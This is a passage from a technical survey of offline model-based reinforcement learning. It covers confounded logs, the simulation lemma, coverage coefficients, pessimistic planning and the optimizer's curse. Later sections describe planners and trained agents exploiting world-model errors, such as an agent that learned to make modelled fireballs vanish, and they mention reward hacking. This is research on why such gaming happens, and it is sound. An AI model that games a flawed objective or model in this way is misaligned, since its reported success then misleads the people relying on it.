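Excitation must also be strong enough relative to the disturbance d. If España and Praly's controller aims for a constant target r instead of zero, the signal is formally rich enough to identify one coefficient. The state can rest exactly on the target, but the estimate is then wrong by d/r. If the target is smaller than the disturbance, this error exceeds 1 and the resting point is unstable, so bursts continue. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* analyses nearly the same system. With a target of 1 and an unmodelled term of 0.9, the output is exactly right, but the estimate settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5.

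Åström also describes a random mechanism that works without slow drift. Sensor noise enters the estimates and makes the coefficients of the controlled system fluctuate. A linear system with random coefficients can occasionally have large excursions, and if the coefficients fluctuate strongly enough, its variance is infinite.

Researchers have disagreed about whether bursting is caused by particular algorithms. A reviewer of Anderson's paper objected that the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich do not burst. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, instead attributes bursting to the objective of fitting recent data. When the signals are as small as 0.01, a disturbance of 0.01 can look exactly like an error of 1 in a coefficient. The estimate moves to the wrong value, and a later large signal exposes the mistake. Tsakalis proves that arbitrarily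 small disturbances can cause repeated bursts in a wide class of algorithms. The size of the worst bursts depends on the range of parameter values the algorithm allows and does not shrink to zero with the disturbance. This fits Anderson's explanation fairly well, since the drift still requires a period of weak excitation.

Anderson's remedy was a richer input signal. Tsakalis compares three remedies that don't change the input, using a simulation that alternates between long periods with a weak reference signal and short periods with a strong one. An ordinary adaptive controller bursts at the start of each strong period. A *dead zone*, which stops updates when the prediction error is small enough to be noise, makes the bursts much smaller, but the tracking error in the strong periods comes close to 2. *Set-membership estimation* maintains the set of all parameter values consistent with the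 data and a known limit on the noise. Using the centre of that set as the estimate reduces the error to about 0.2. Ordinary updates restricted to the set work best. After data from the first burst have ruled out the dangerous values, this controller has no more large bursts, and its error goes to zero in the strong periods.

When the simulation starts with a strong period, the first large burst never happens, so the remaining set of possible values is much larger and small errors persist for longer. All three remedies require a limit on the disturbance, and their guarantees do not cover a system that changes over time. During a quiet period, the real coefficients can change without visibly affecting the output, so the estimator has no prediction error to correct until the signals grow again.

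### When the log omits the reason for an action

The cart's log was uninformative because the command never varied independently of the position. A log with widely varied actions can still mislead a planner if the behaviour policy responded to something the log omits.

Consider 1,000 moments of driving, in 100 of which there is a hazard ahead. The driver sees the hazards, but the log records only whether the driver braked and whether a collision followed. Braking reduces the chance of a collision from 80% to 20% when there is a hazard, and there are no collisions otherwise. The expected numbers are:

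| Situation | Driver's action | Moments | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Braked | 90 | 18 |
| Hazard | Did not brake | 10 | 8 |
| No hazard | Braked | 90 | 0 |
| No hazard | Did not brake | 810 | 0 |

Without the first column, the data show collisions after 18 of 180 braking moments (10%) and 8 of the other 820 (about 1%), so braking looks ten times as dangerous as not braking. A planner that uses these figures will never brake, and its collision rate will be 8%, compared with 2.6% for the driver. Always braking would have reduced the rate to 2%.

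The model's figures are correct predictions of what happens after this driver brakes. They are wrong for a planner that imposes the action without seeing the hazard. With h for the hidden cause and o for the outcome, the two probabilities are

P(o | u) = Σ P(o | h, u) P(h | u) when someone observes the action, and

P(o | do(u)) = Σ P(o | h, u) P(h) when the planner imposes it.

Both sums run over the values of h, and do(u) is the standard notation for an imposed action. In the first formula, P(h | u) is 50% because the driver's braking is evidence of a hazard. The second formula uses P(h), which stays at 10% because the planner's braking is not evidence of a hazard. Statisticians call h a *confounder*. Held-out data from the same driver would agree with the misleading figures, and more data would only make them more precise. The Gram matrix would not reveal the problem either, because the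 log contains many examples of both actions.

A hidden hazard can also mislead a policy that imitates the driver. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a well-known example in which the recordings show the car's brake indicator. The hazard makes the driver brake and the light come on, so the imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is already on.

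### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in sequence models, such as language models, which predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not on what the expert knew, learns that the prize follows with probability 1 whichever box is opened. If the model picks a box itself, the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

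The mistake can occur even if the model describes the expert and the environment perfectly. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the model imitates the expert and counts its own choices as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so choosing a machine and losing doubles the odds that it is the best. In two of the three runs they show, the model mostly repeated a wrong choice for 20 rounds. When they treated its past choices as imposed actions, so that only the results counted as evidence, it found the best machine in all three.

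When the model chose an action, the correction leaves out the factor for the probability that the expert would have chosen it. This requires knowing which variables influenced the expert. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to make the correction. The model acts, its own action stays in the history, and the expert says what the right action would have been. Fixed recordings cannot provide such answers. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's action may have a different hidden cause. This problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues did not solve it, and they concluded that a solution needs assumptions about the hidden causes.

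Later work has applied the argument to more realistic agents. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes an expert trader who buys when a stock is about to rise and sells when it is about to fall, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained on these records without the trader's information predicts a profit from any trade. Language models have a related problem when they treat their own earlier text as if an informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, a log that includes the hazards would give the right collision rates for both actions.

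If the log cannot include the hidden cause, some of the actions have to be random. If a computer had applied the brakes at random moments, regardless of what the driver saw, the collision rate at those moments would be about 2%. The log has to mark which actions were random, because otherwise the driver's own braking would still distort the estimate. The cart's test signal did not need to be marked this way, because the log already contained everything the cart's controller responded to. Measuring the 8% figure the same way would be unsafe, because it would require disabling the brakes at random in traffic.

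## From data coverage to a bound on planning loss

A model fitted to a log will have some error, even if the log records varied actions and every relevant cause. Reinforcement learning researchers use two steps to bound how much return a planner can lose because of this error. They convert error in one-step predictions into error in a policy's predicted return, then account for the difference between the states and actions in the log and those the policy would visit.

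### The simulation lemma

The first step is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares how a policy performs in the real environment and in the model. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct. The policy's *value* V(s) is its expected discounted return from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) is the same quantity in the model. Both lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

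Let P(s′|s) be the real probability that the policy leads from s to s′, and P̂(s′|s) the model's probability. The *L1 error* at s is |P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)| summed over all next states s′. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so an L1 error of 0.01 means the model puts 0.5% of the probability on the wrong states. Suppose the L1 error is at most ε at every state.

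A state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V(s) = r(s) + γΣP(s′|s)V(s′), and V̂(s) follows the same equation with P̂ and V̂. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and adding and subtracting γΣP̂(s′|s)V(s′), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γΣ[P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)]V(s′) + γΣP̂(s′|s)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the cost of one wrong prediction. The differences P − P̂ add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from V does not change this sum. If the constant is the midpoint of V's range, what remains of V is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size, and the first term is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second term carries over the gap from later states. If Δ is the largest gap at any state, this term is at most γΔ. Therefore

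Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong prediction can affect all later rewards, and the other because a new error can occur at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5. Even if a model places 99.5% of the probability correctly at every step, its estimate of a policy's value could be off by almost half of the maximum value.

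### A tighter bound

The true worst case is smaller than the bound from the usual proof of the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this proof counts another ε/2 of the total probability as misplaced at every step, as if none had been misplaced before. With ε = 0.01, the misplaced probability adds up to 1 after 200 steps and to 2 after 400, though it cannot exceed 1.

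Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the probability that is still in the right place. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε/2 of it, so after t steps at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains, or 37% after 200 steps. The expected rewards at step t can differ by at most the misplaced share, and adding up the discounted differences gives

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ Σγᵗ[1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

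For γ = 0.99 and a maximum value of 100, the two bounds are:

| L1 error per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.03 | 148.5 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

Above an error of about 0.02, the older bound exceeds 100 and is uninformative. Some environments reach the new bound exactly, so it cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks down for good, which has a 0.5% chance of happening at each step. A model without breakdowns predicts a value of 100, while the real value is 66.9. A log of 100 steps has a 61% chance of containing no breakdown.

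These bounds apply to a single policy, whereas a planner compares many. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment and π̂ the best in the model. The planner's regret is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the value of the policy that is best in the real environment, and the last is how much it overestimates the value of π̂, the policy the planner chose. The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The regret is therefore at most twice the bound for a single policy, or 66.2 in the example with an error of 0.01.

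Shorter plans limit the error in value that an inaccurate model can cause. For H steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr's method gives a maximum error of H − (2/ε)(1 − (1 − ε/2)ᴴ). With ε = 0.01, the maximum error is 0.32 out of 12 for a 12-step plan, but 21 out of 100 for a 100-step plan.

The L1 error can penalise small mistakes in a robot's world model heavily. If the model predicts a single position for the block and misses by a tenth of a millimetre, the predicted and true distributions do not overlap and the L1 error is 2, the same as for a miss of a metre. Other versions of the lemma use the distance between states instead, but they require an assumption about how quickly the environment's response can change.

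### The concentrability coefficient

The lemma assumes a limit on the error at every state, but training can only keep the error small on average over the log. A version of the lemma for average error follows the gap in value along a policy's path in the real environment instead of taking the gap's maximum. Let d(s, a) be the share of time the policy spends at each state-action pair there, with later steps discounted. The gap in value is then at most γ/(2(1 − γ)²) times the average L1 error under d.

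The log has its own shares, ρ(s, a). The policy's concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C = max d(s, a)/ρ(s, a).

No state-action pair is more than C times as frequent under the policy as it is in the log. The model's average error under the policy is therefore at most C times its average error on the log.

Suppose a good policy for the block task pushes from the right on half of its steps, while only 0.5% of the steps in the log are pushes from the right. The coefficient is then at least 0.5/0.005 = 100, because a ratio of totals cannot exceed the largest individual ratio. If the average error on the log is 0.001 and all of it comes from pushes from the right, the average error on those pushes is 0.2. The average error over the policy's steps is then 0.1, which is 100 times the average on the log.

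Bounds based on the amount of data grow only about tenfold. A log of 20,000 steps would contain 100 pushes from the right, compared with 10,000 if the good policy had produced it. Statistical error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the error on those pushes is √(10,000/100) = 10 times as large. In general, the coefficient multiplies the mean squared error, and the bound on value depends on the square root of that product. Restoring the original accuracy takes 100 times as much data.

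This kind of coverage requires much less than a recording of every plan. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the example of an environment with one state and two actions, recorded while a policy chose between them at random. Any given sequence of 20 actions appears in about one recording in a million, so a method that reweights whole recordings to evaluate a new policy may need a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the horizon. But each action makes up half of the log, so the concentrability coefficient of any policy is at most 2. A model can combine steps from different recordings, as long as the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If the model has to predict from the whole history instead, the log must cover histories, and the coefficient can grow exponentially with the horizon.

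If the log contains no example of a state-action pair that the policy visits, the coefficient C is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues for environments with finitely many states. If C is finite for the optimal policy, some algorithm can come close to the optimum with an amount of data proportional to C, but if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy's.

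A maximum can overstate the problem, however, since one missing pair makes it infinite even if the policy almost never goes there. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, replaces the maximum with a threshold c. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most

δ + √(cη ln 2/2),

where δ is the probability that the policy enters a branch whose ratio exceeds c, and η is the model's excess prediction loss per recorded episode, in bits. Suppose that a policy leaves the well-covered branches in 1% of episodes, with c = 100 and η = 0.001. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20, even though the maximum ratio may be infinite. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. The ratios in this result are over full histories, so they can become very large in long episodes.

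### Covering every policy or one good policy

In Ross and Bagnell (2012), *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the average version of the lemma becomes a bound on regret. They study the simplest procedure, in which an engineer collects a log, fits a model, and plans with it. If the planner finds the best policy in the model, its regret relative to any other policy π′ is at most

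½(C_π̂ + C_π′) × γ/(1 − γ)² × (average L1 error on the log),

where C_π̂ is the coefficient of the policy that the planner chose and C_π′ that of the comparison policy. They also construct examples where the bound holds with equality.

The coefficient of the comparison policy is unavoidable, because nobody can expect to match a policy that spends most of its time where there is almost no data. The planner's own coefficient is a bigger difficulty, because the planner's policy is unknown until the model exists, so a guarantee made in advance has to cover every policy it might choose. Ross and Bagnell expect the worst case to occur in practice because of model exploitation.

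Researchers call a limit on the coefficients of all policies *all-policy coverage*. A log that records each of N state-action pairs equally often provides it, but a policy that spends all its time at one pair then has a coefficient of N. For a grid of 100 million states with ten actions each, N is a billion. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, so a log would have to cover nearly all of them.

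*Single-policy coverage* requires a finite coefficient for only one good policy, so it is much easier to satisfy. Recordings of competent human drivers, for instance, cover competent human driving. But single-policy coverage is not enough for Ross and Bagnell's procedure, in which the planner's policy may be arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data. One solution is to run the planner's policy, add the results to the log, and fit the model again. If collecting new data is impossible, the planner has to choose its policy in a different way.

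### The theorem of Uehara and Sun

In Uehara and Sun (2021), *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, the planner chooses its policy in three steps:

1. It fits a model to n recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class of candidate models.
2. It keeps every candidate whose predictions on the log are close enough to those of the fitted model. The permitted mean squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
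3. It gives each policy the lowest value that the policy has in any remaining model, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Write L(π) for the lowest value of policy π. The regret relative to any comparison policy π* has three parts, as before:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The second bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest L. If the real environment is among the remaining models, L(π̂) is at most V(π̂), so the third bracket cannot be positive either. In ordinary planning, bounding the third bracket requires coverage of every policy. Here, only the first bracket can be positive, and it depends on how well the log covers π*.

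To limit the first bracket, Uehara and Sun apply the simulation lemma to π* and then move from the policy's visits to the log's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ k(1 − γ)⁻² √(C† ln(k′M/δ)/n).

Here k and k′ are fixed constants, M is the number of candidate models, and C† is a refined concentrability coefficient. For each candidate, Uehara and Sun divide its mean squared error under π* by its mean squared error on the log, and C† is the largest of these ratios. C† never exceeds the ordinary coefficient, and it can be much smaller because a gap in the log does no harm if every candidate predicts correctly there.

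The guarantee depends on three premises, the first of which is that the class contains the real environment. This is a strong assumption, but it gives a better result than similar assumptions about value functions, which many algorithms learn directly, without a model. Che reviews a 2022 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues in which the amount of data needed can grow with the cube root of the number of states, even though the class contains every policy's value function and the data distribution's coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. The log in this counterexample may contain states that no policy can reach, which Che compares to recordings of a cleaning robot that someone has put on a shelf.

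The second premise is that the estimate is pessimistic, meaning L(π) never exceeds the real value. Uehara and Sun prove that this holds with high probability if the first premise holds and the permitted distance in step 2 is large enough. The proof also assumes that the planner can solve the problem in step 3. Searching for the best policy and the worst model together is difficult outside small environments, and practical algorithms only approximate the solution.

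The third premise is coverage of the comparison policy. The bound holds for all covered policies at once, each with its own coefficient, so the planner can be run without identifying them. If the log comes from one behaviour policy and matches its discounted visits, that policy has an ordinary coefficient of 1. With enough data, the planner will do nearly as well as the behaviour policy, and it may do better by combining good parts of different recordings. But if every covered policy is bad, the theorem does not rule out a bad result.

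The bound requires many transitions when the horizon is long. Suppose that k and k′ are 1, that there are five million candidate models, and that δ is 1%, so the logarithm is about 20. With γ = 0.99, limiting the regret to 10 out of 100 takes about 20 million transitions if C† is 1 and two billion if it is 100. The real constants may differ, so these figures mainly show how the requirement scales.

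*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines a Bayesian version of the coefficient, which averages over plausible models instead of taking the worst one. It is never larger than the worst-case coefficient and can be finite when that one is infinite. Bayesian guarantees hold on average over a prior distribution of environments, so they may fail in a particular environment that is unlikely under the prior.

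### Covering an action that the log does not contain

The ordinary coefficient treats every state-action pair as separate. In a linear model, data about one action also constrain predictions about others. Suppose that the next state is Wφ(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, where φ is a known list of features and W is an unknown matrix. Let Σ_ρ be the average of φφᵀ over the log, which is the Gram matrix divided by the number of steps, and let Σ_π be the same average over the policy's visits. The ratio of visit frequencies then gives way to a ratio of these two matrices:

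C̄ = max over x of (xᵀΣ_π x)/(xᵀΣ_ρ x).

Researchers call this the *relative condition number*. It compares how large the features are along each direction x in feature space under the policy and in the log. Uehara and Sun prove that C† is at most C̄ times the number of features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, C̄ equals the ordinary coefficient.

For example, suppose the distance a block slides is a constant plus a multiple of the push strength u, so the features are (1, u). Half of the recorded pushes have strength 0 and half have strength 1. Σ_ρ then has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). A policy that always pushes with strength 1 has a C̄ of 2, the same as its ordinary coefficient. A policy that always pushes with strength 2 has an infinite ordinary coefficient, because no recorded push has that strength, but its C̄ is only 10. For the two-wheeled robot recorded driving nearly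 straight, turning on the spot has a C̄ of 401.

The figure of 10 assumes a linear response, as the robot's standard errors do, so it would be the same even if the block tipped over at strength 2.

The log needs to excite only the directions that the comparison policy uses. Although the cart's log isn't enough to identify its dynamics, the logged rule u = −x has a C̄ of 1. C̄ is infinite for any other rule of the form u = −kx, so the theorem guarantees only a result close to that of the logged controller.

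Other kinds of structure also reduce the requirement. In a *factored* environment, the state consists of several variables, each of which depends on only a few others. The log then has to cover each small group of variables, but not every combination of the groups. Suppose ten independent switches are each on 50% of the time in the log and 90% of the time under a good policy. The ratio for all ten being on is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, but the ratio for each switch is only 1.8. The bound also grows with the number of variables, though more slowly.

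These results are more limited when features have to be learned from data, as they are in neural networks. Uehara and Sun extend the theorem to *low-rank* environments, where the transition probabilities are linear in features that the planner does not know. The extension also requires a finite ratio between the probabilities that the comparison policy and the behaviour policy give to each action, so the behaviour policy must sometimes take any action that the comparison policy would take in the same state.

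A well-excited Gram matrix is not enough when only the value functions are linear, because linear value functions do not imply linear transitions. Che describes a 2021 counterexample by Ruosong Wang and colleagues in which the value function of every policy is linear in d known features and the logged data cover every direction in feature space, but any algorithm may still need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples for a horizon of H steps. For 20 features and ten steps, that is ten billion samples.

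### Unknown coefficients and wrong model classes

An engineer can rarely calculate any of these coefficients. The log gives an estimate of ρ, but d depends on which states a policy would visit in the real environment, and the best policy is unknown. Estimating d from the model's rollouts is circular. If the model wrongly predicts that a policy will stay among familiar states, the same error will produce both a bad plan and a small estimated coefficient.

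Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends substitutes for the true coefficient, such as estimated density ratios and ridge leverage scores. A ridge leverage score is the quantity qᵀV⁻¹q from linear regression, with a small term added to V. Steier suggests checking such estimates against a threshold before using a learned policy. If coverage is poor, the engineer should estimate a range for the policy's value and wait for more data before deploying it. These checks can reveal some gaps in the log, but getting a numerical guarantee from the theorem would still require the true coefficient.

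Even the average L1 error can't be measured directly because, as Ross and Bagnell note, a log contains only samples of the next state, not its full distribution. They replace the L1 error with √(2K), where K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much likelihood the model loses compared with the true distribution. Maximum likelihood makes K as small as the model class allows. But the measured prediction loss also includes the environment's randomness, and without knowing how large that is, an engineer can't tell how much of the loss is model error.

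The more serious problem is that the real environment is rarely in the model class. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but part of the error no longer shrinks with more data, and the coverage coefficients multiply that part. Suppose the best model in the class has an average L1 error of 0.001 on the log, both coefficients are 100, and γ is 0.9. Even with unlimited data, the bound on regret is 100 × 90 × 0.001 = 9, out of a maximum value of 10. Steier lists offline reinforcement learning with a wrong model class as poorly understood.

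A wrong model class also makes the pessimism of Uehara and Sun's planner unreliable. Suppose that friction depends on the direction the block slides, but every candidate model assumes it is the same in all directions. As the log grows, the planner keeps only candidates increasingly close to the best-fitting constant. These candidates are all wrong and make increasingly similar predictions, so the lowest value among them can be higher than the real value.

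## Why planners seek out a model's errors

Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each with a true value of 0. The model's prediction for each plan is the true value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each prediction is unbiased. But the planner picks the plan with the highest of the ten predictions, so it overestimates the value of its chosen plan by 1.54 on average.

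### Choosing the plan with the highest prediction

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the best. For n plans of equal value, the average overestimate is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a number below x. The result is about 2.5 for 100 plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

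*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the effect without assuming a normal distribution. The chosen plan's predicted value is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Because the predictions are unbiased, the truly best plan's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen plan's must average at least zero.

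The overestimate is close to its worst when plans have equal values. If two plans differ in value by 2, the average overestimate is 0.21, compared with 0.56 if they are equal. Smith and Winkler also point out that estimates often share errors, which reduces the overestimate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate halves, because an error common to all plans doesn't affect which plan is chosen.

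Picking the plan with the highest predicted value does much more harm when the training data cover only some of the plans, because the predictions for the others are worse. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0. The predictions for 90 well-covered plans have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and those for 10 poorly covered plans have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The planner picks one of the 10 poorly covered plans 99.7% of the time and overrates it by about 3.1 on average. If all 100 plans were well covered, the average overestimate would be 0.25.

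The poorly covered plans often win even if they are worse:

| How much more the well-covered plans are worth | A poorly covered plan wins, out of 100 plans | Out of 1,000 plans in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 42% | 99% |

In the last two rows, a larger search makes the planner's choice much worse because each additional poorly covered plan is another chance of a large overestimate. The added well-covered plans barely change the highest prediction.

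Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each prediction towards a prior estimate, and to shrink unreliable predictions more. If true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, predictions with a standard error of 0.1 keep 99% of their size and those with a standard error of 2 keep 20%. Applying this in a planner requires knowing which predictions are unreliable.

### Longer searches and gradients

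In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested how the number of search rounds affects the plans found by the cross-entropy method. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences per round, and they executed its current plan in a simulator after every round. The share of 148 problems that the plan solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling.

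Early in the search, candidate plans differ mostly in real quality. After ten rounds, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did. Once the planner has found several good plans, the remaining differences between their predicted costs are mostly errors, and further rounds select for those errors.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors in this task to faulty data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. When they trained the model further on corrected positions, the final plan solved 82% of the problems. A planner can therefore exploit errors that come from wrong labels as well as from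 missing data.

Limiting actions to the recorded range is not always enough. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside that range, yet the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With the limit, it still failed on 16%. The model mispredicted sequences of actions that were individually ordinary.

In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the agent failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems it had previously solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Replanning hides much of this loss. In the two-room task, the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds, and the agent solved 88% of the problems with a second plan.

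Planners that follow the gradient of the predicted score can exploit errors more directly. Let J(a) be the true score of a plan a and e(a) the model's error, so that the predicted score is J(a) + e(a). Each step then follows ∇J + ∇e, and even a small error can have a steep gradient. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Gradients also find errors efficiently in plans with many numbers. A plan of 12 two-dimensional actions has 24 numbers, and a step along ∇e changes the error about five times (√24) as much as a typical random step of the same length.

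*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compared the two kinds of search in a simulated maze. With gradients, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the real distance did not. With the cross-entropy method, which searches by sampling, there was almost no gap between the two distances. But sampling isn't safe in general. Tian and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method lost no solved problems in a point maze but lost half of them in the two-room task with the same type of model.

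More data only partly solved the problem in the maze study. The study ran the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the results. Success in the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but in two other tasks it stayed at 76% and 80%. The study then used adversarial training, which slightly alters each recorded state and action in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway. Success rose to 98% in the maze and to 92% and 96% in the other tasks. This method adds no new observations, but it makes the model's predictions change more smoothly with the actions. The planner had therefore been partly exploiting abrupt changes in its predictions, which more recordings had not removed.

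### Training a policy inside the model

A planner that searches at decision time gets a new observation after each action, but a policy that trains inside the model can go through millions of predicted steps without one. Every update reinforces whatever raised the predicted return. The policy also visits different states as it changes, and according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on these states. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned video model, describes realistic but physically wrong videos in which the robot appears to succeed.

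Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) observed this problem early on. They trained an agent in a learned version of a game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The model had learned from 10,000 rounds of random play. In early experiments, the agent found movements that kept the modelled monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither was possible in the real game. The agent's input included the model's hidden state, which made it easier for the agent to find actions that manipulated that state.

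Ha and Schmidhuber made their model harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. With very little randomness, agents scored 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 that a random policy scored. At the best setting, they scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the real score fell to 753. Exploitation explains only part of the first result, because with so little randomness the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the agents did, and the agents had no fireballs to learn from.

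The amount of optimization matters as much as the model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them. In practice, planners do not always exploit a model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that involved swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum. It suggests that this was probably because the planner used a short horizon and replanned at every step. The test covered one task, with three training runs.

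### Models that reverse the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies, and not by the size of its errors. Let J(π) be the real value of policy π and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. For a given task and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

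The paper sets aside two kinds of model. A *trivial* model gives every policy the same value, so it provides no reason to choose one over another. An *equivalent* model ranks all policies in the correct order, even if its values are wrong. The main question is whether any other model can avoid reversing the order of some pair of policies.

If the set contains all *non-stationary* policies, which can change their action probabilities from step to step, the answer is no. A model that isn't equivalent but reverses no pair must differ from reality about a tie. For example, it may rate π and π′ equally when π is really better. This tie becomes a reversal when π′ is mixed with a small share of a policy that the model rates higher. The value of a mixture is a weighted average, so the model rates the mixture above π, while π is still really better if the share is small enough. If the model rates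 no policy higher, mixing a small share of a lower-rated policy into π works instead.

The second theorem covers *stationary* policies, which use the same action probabilities whenever they are in the same state. It applies to any set that contains an *open* subset, meaning roughly that all the probabilities can vary slightly and independently. The proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ with respect to these probabilities:

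1. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step can increase one value and decrease the other. The policies on either side of that step form a reversed pair.
2. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset, they do so for all stationary policies. This follows because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The model then ranks all policies correctly, so it is equivalent.

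The theorem still applies when the planner is restricted to policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, because the set of all such policies also contains an open subset. It also applies when the planner is restricted to nearly deterministic policies. The results assume finitely many states and actions.

The definition follows one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which the transition model is correct but the reward function is wrong. In that setting, for almost any finite set of policies and any true reward function, some non-trivial reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such general guarantee. One reason is that a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, which also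 must be non-negative and sum to 1.

Its counterexample has two states and three policies. The first policy earns a reward of 1 in both states, the second earns it in only one, and the third never earns it. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same, correct order, so no model ranks them differently without a reversal, and no model can mislead the planner in this example. The counterexample therefore rules out an exact counterpart to the theorem about rewards, but it does not show that finite sets of policies are dangerous. If a planner compares a few policies whose real values all differ by more than g, any model whose estimate of each value is off by less than g/2 will rank them correctly.

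### How far ahead a slightly wrong model can plan

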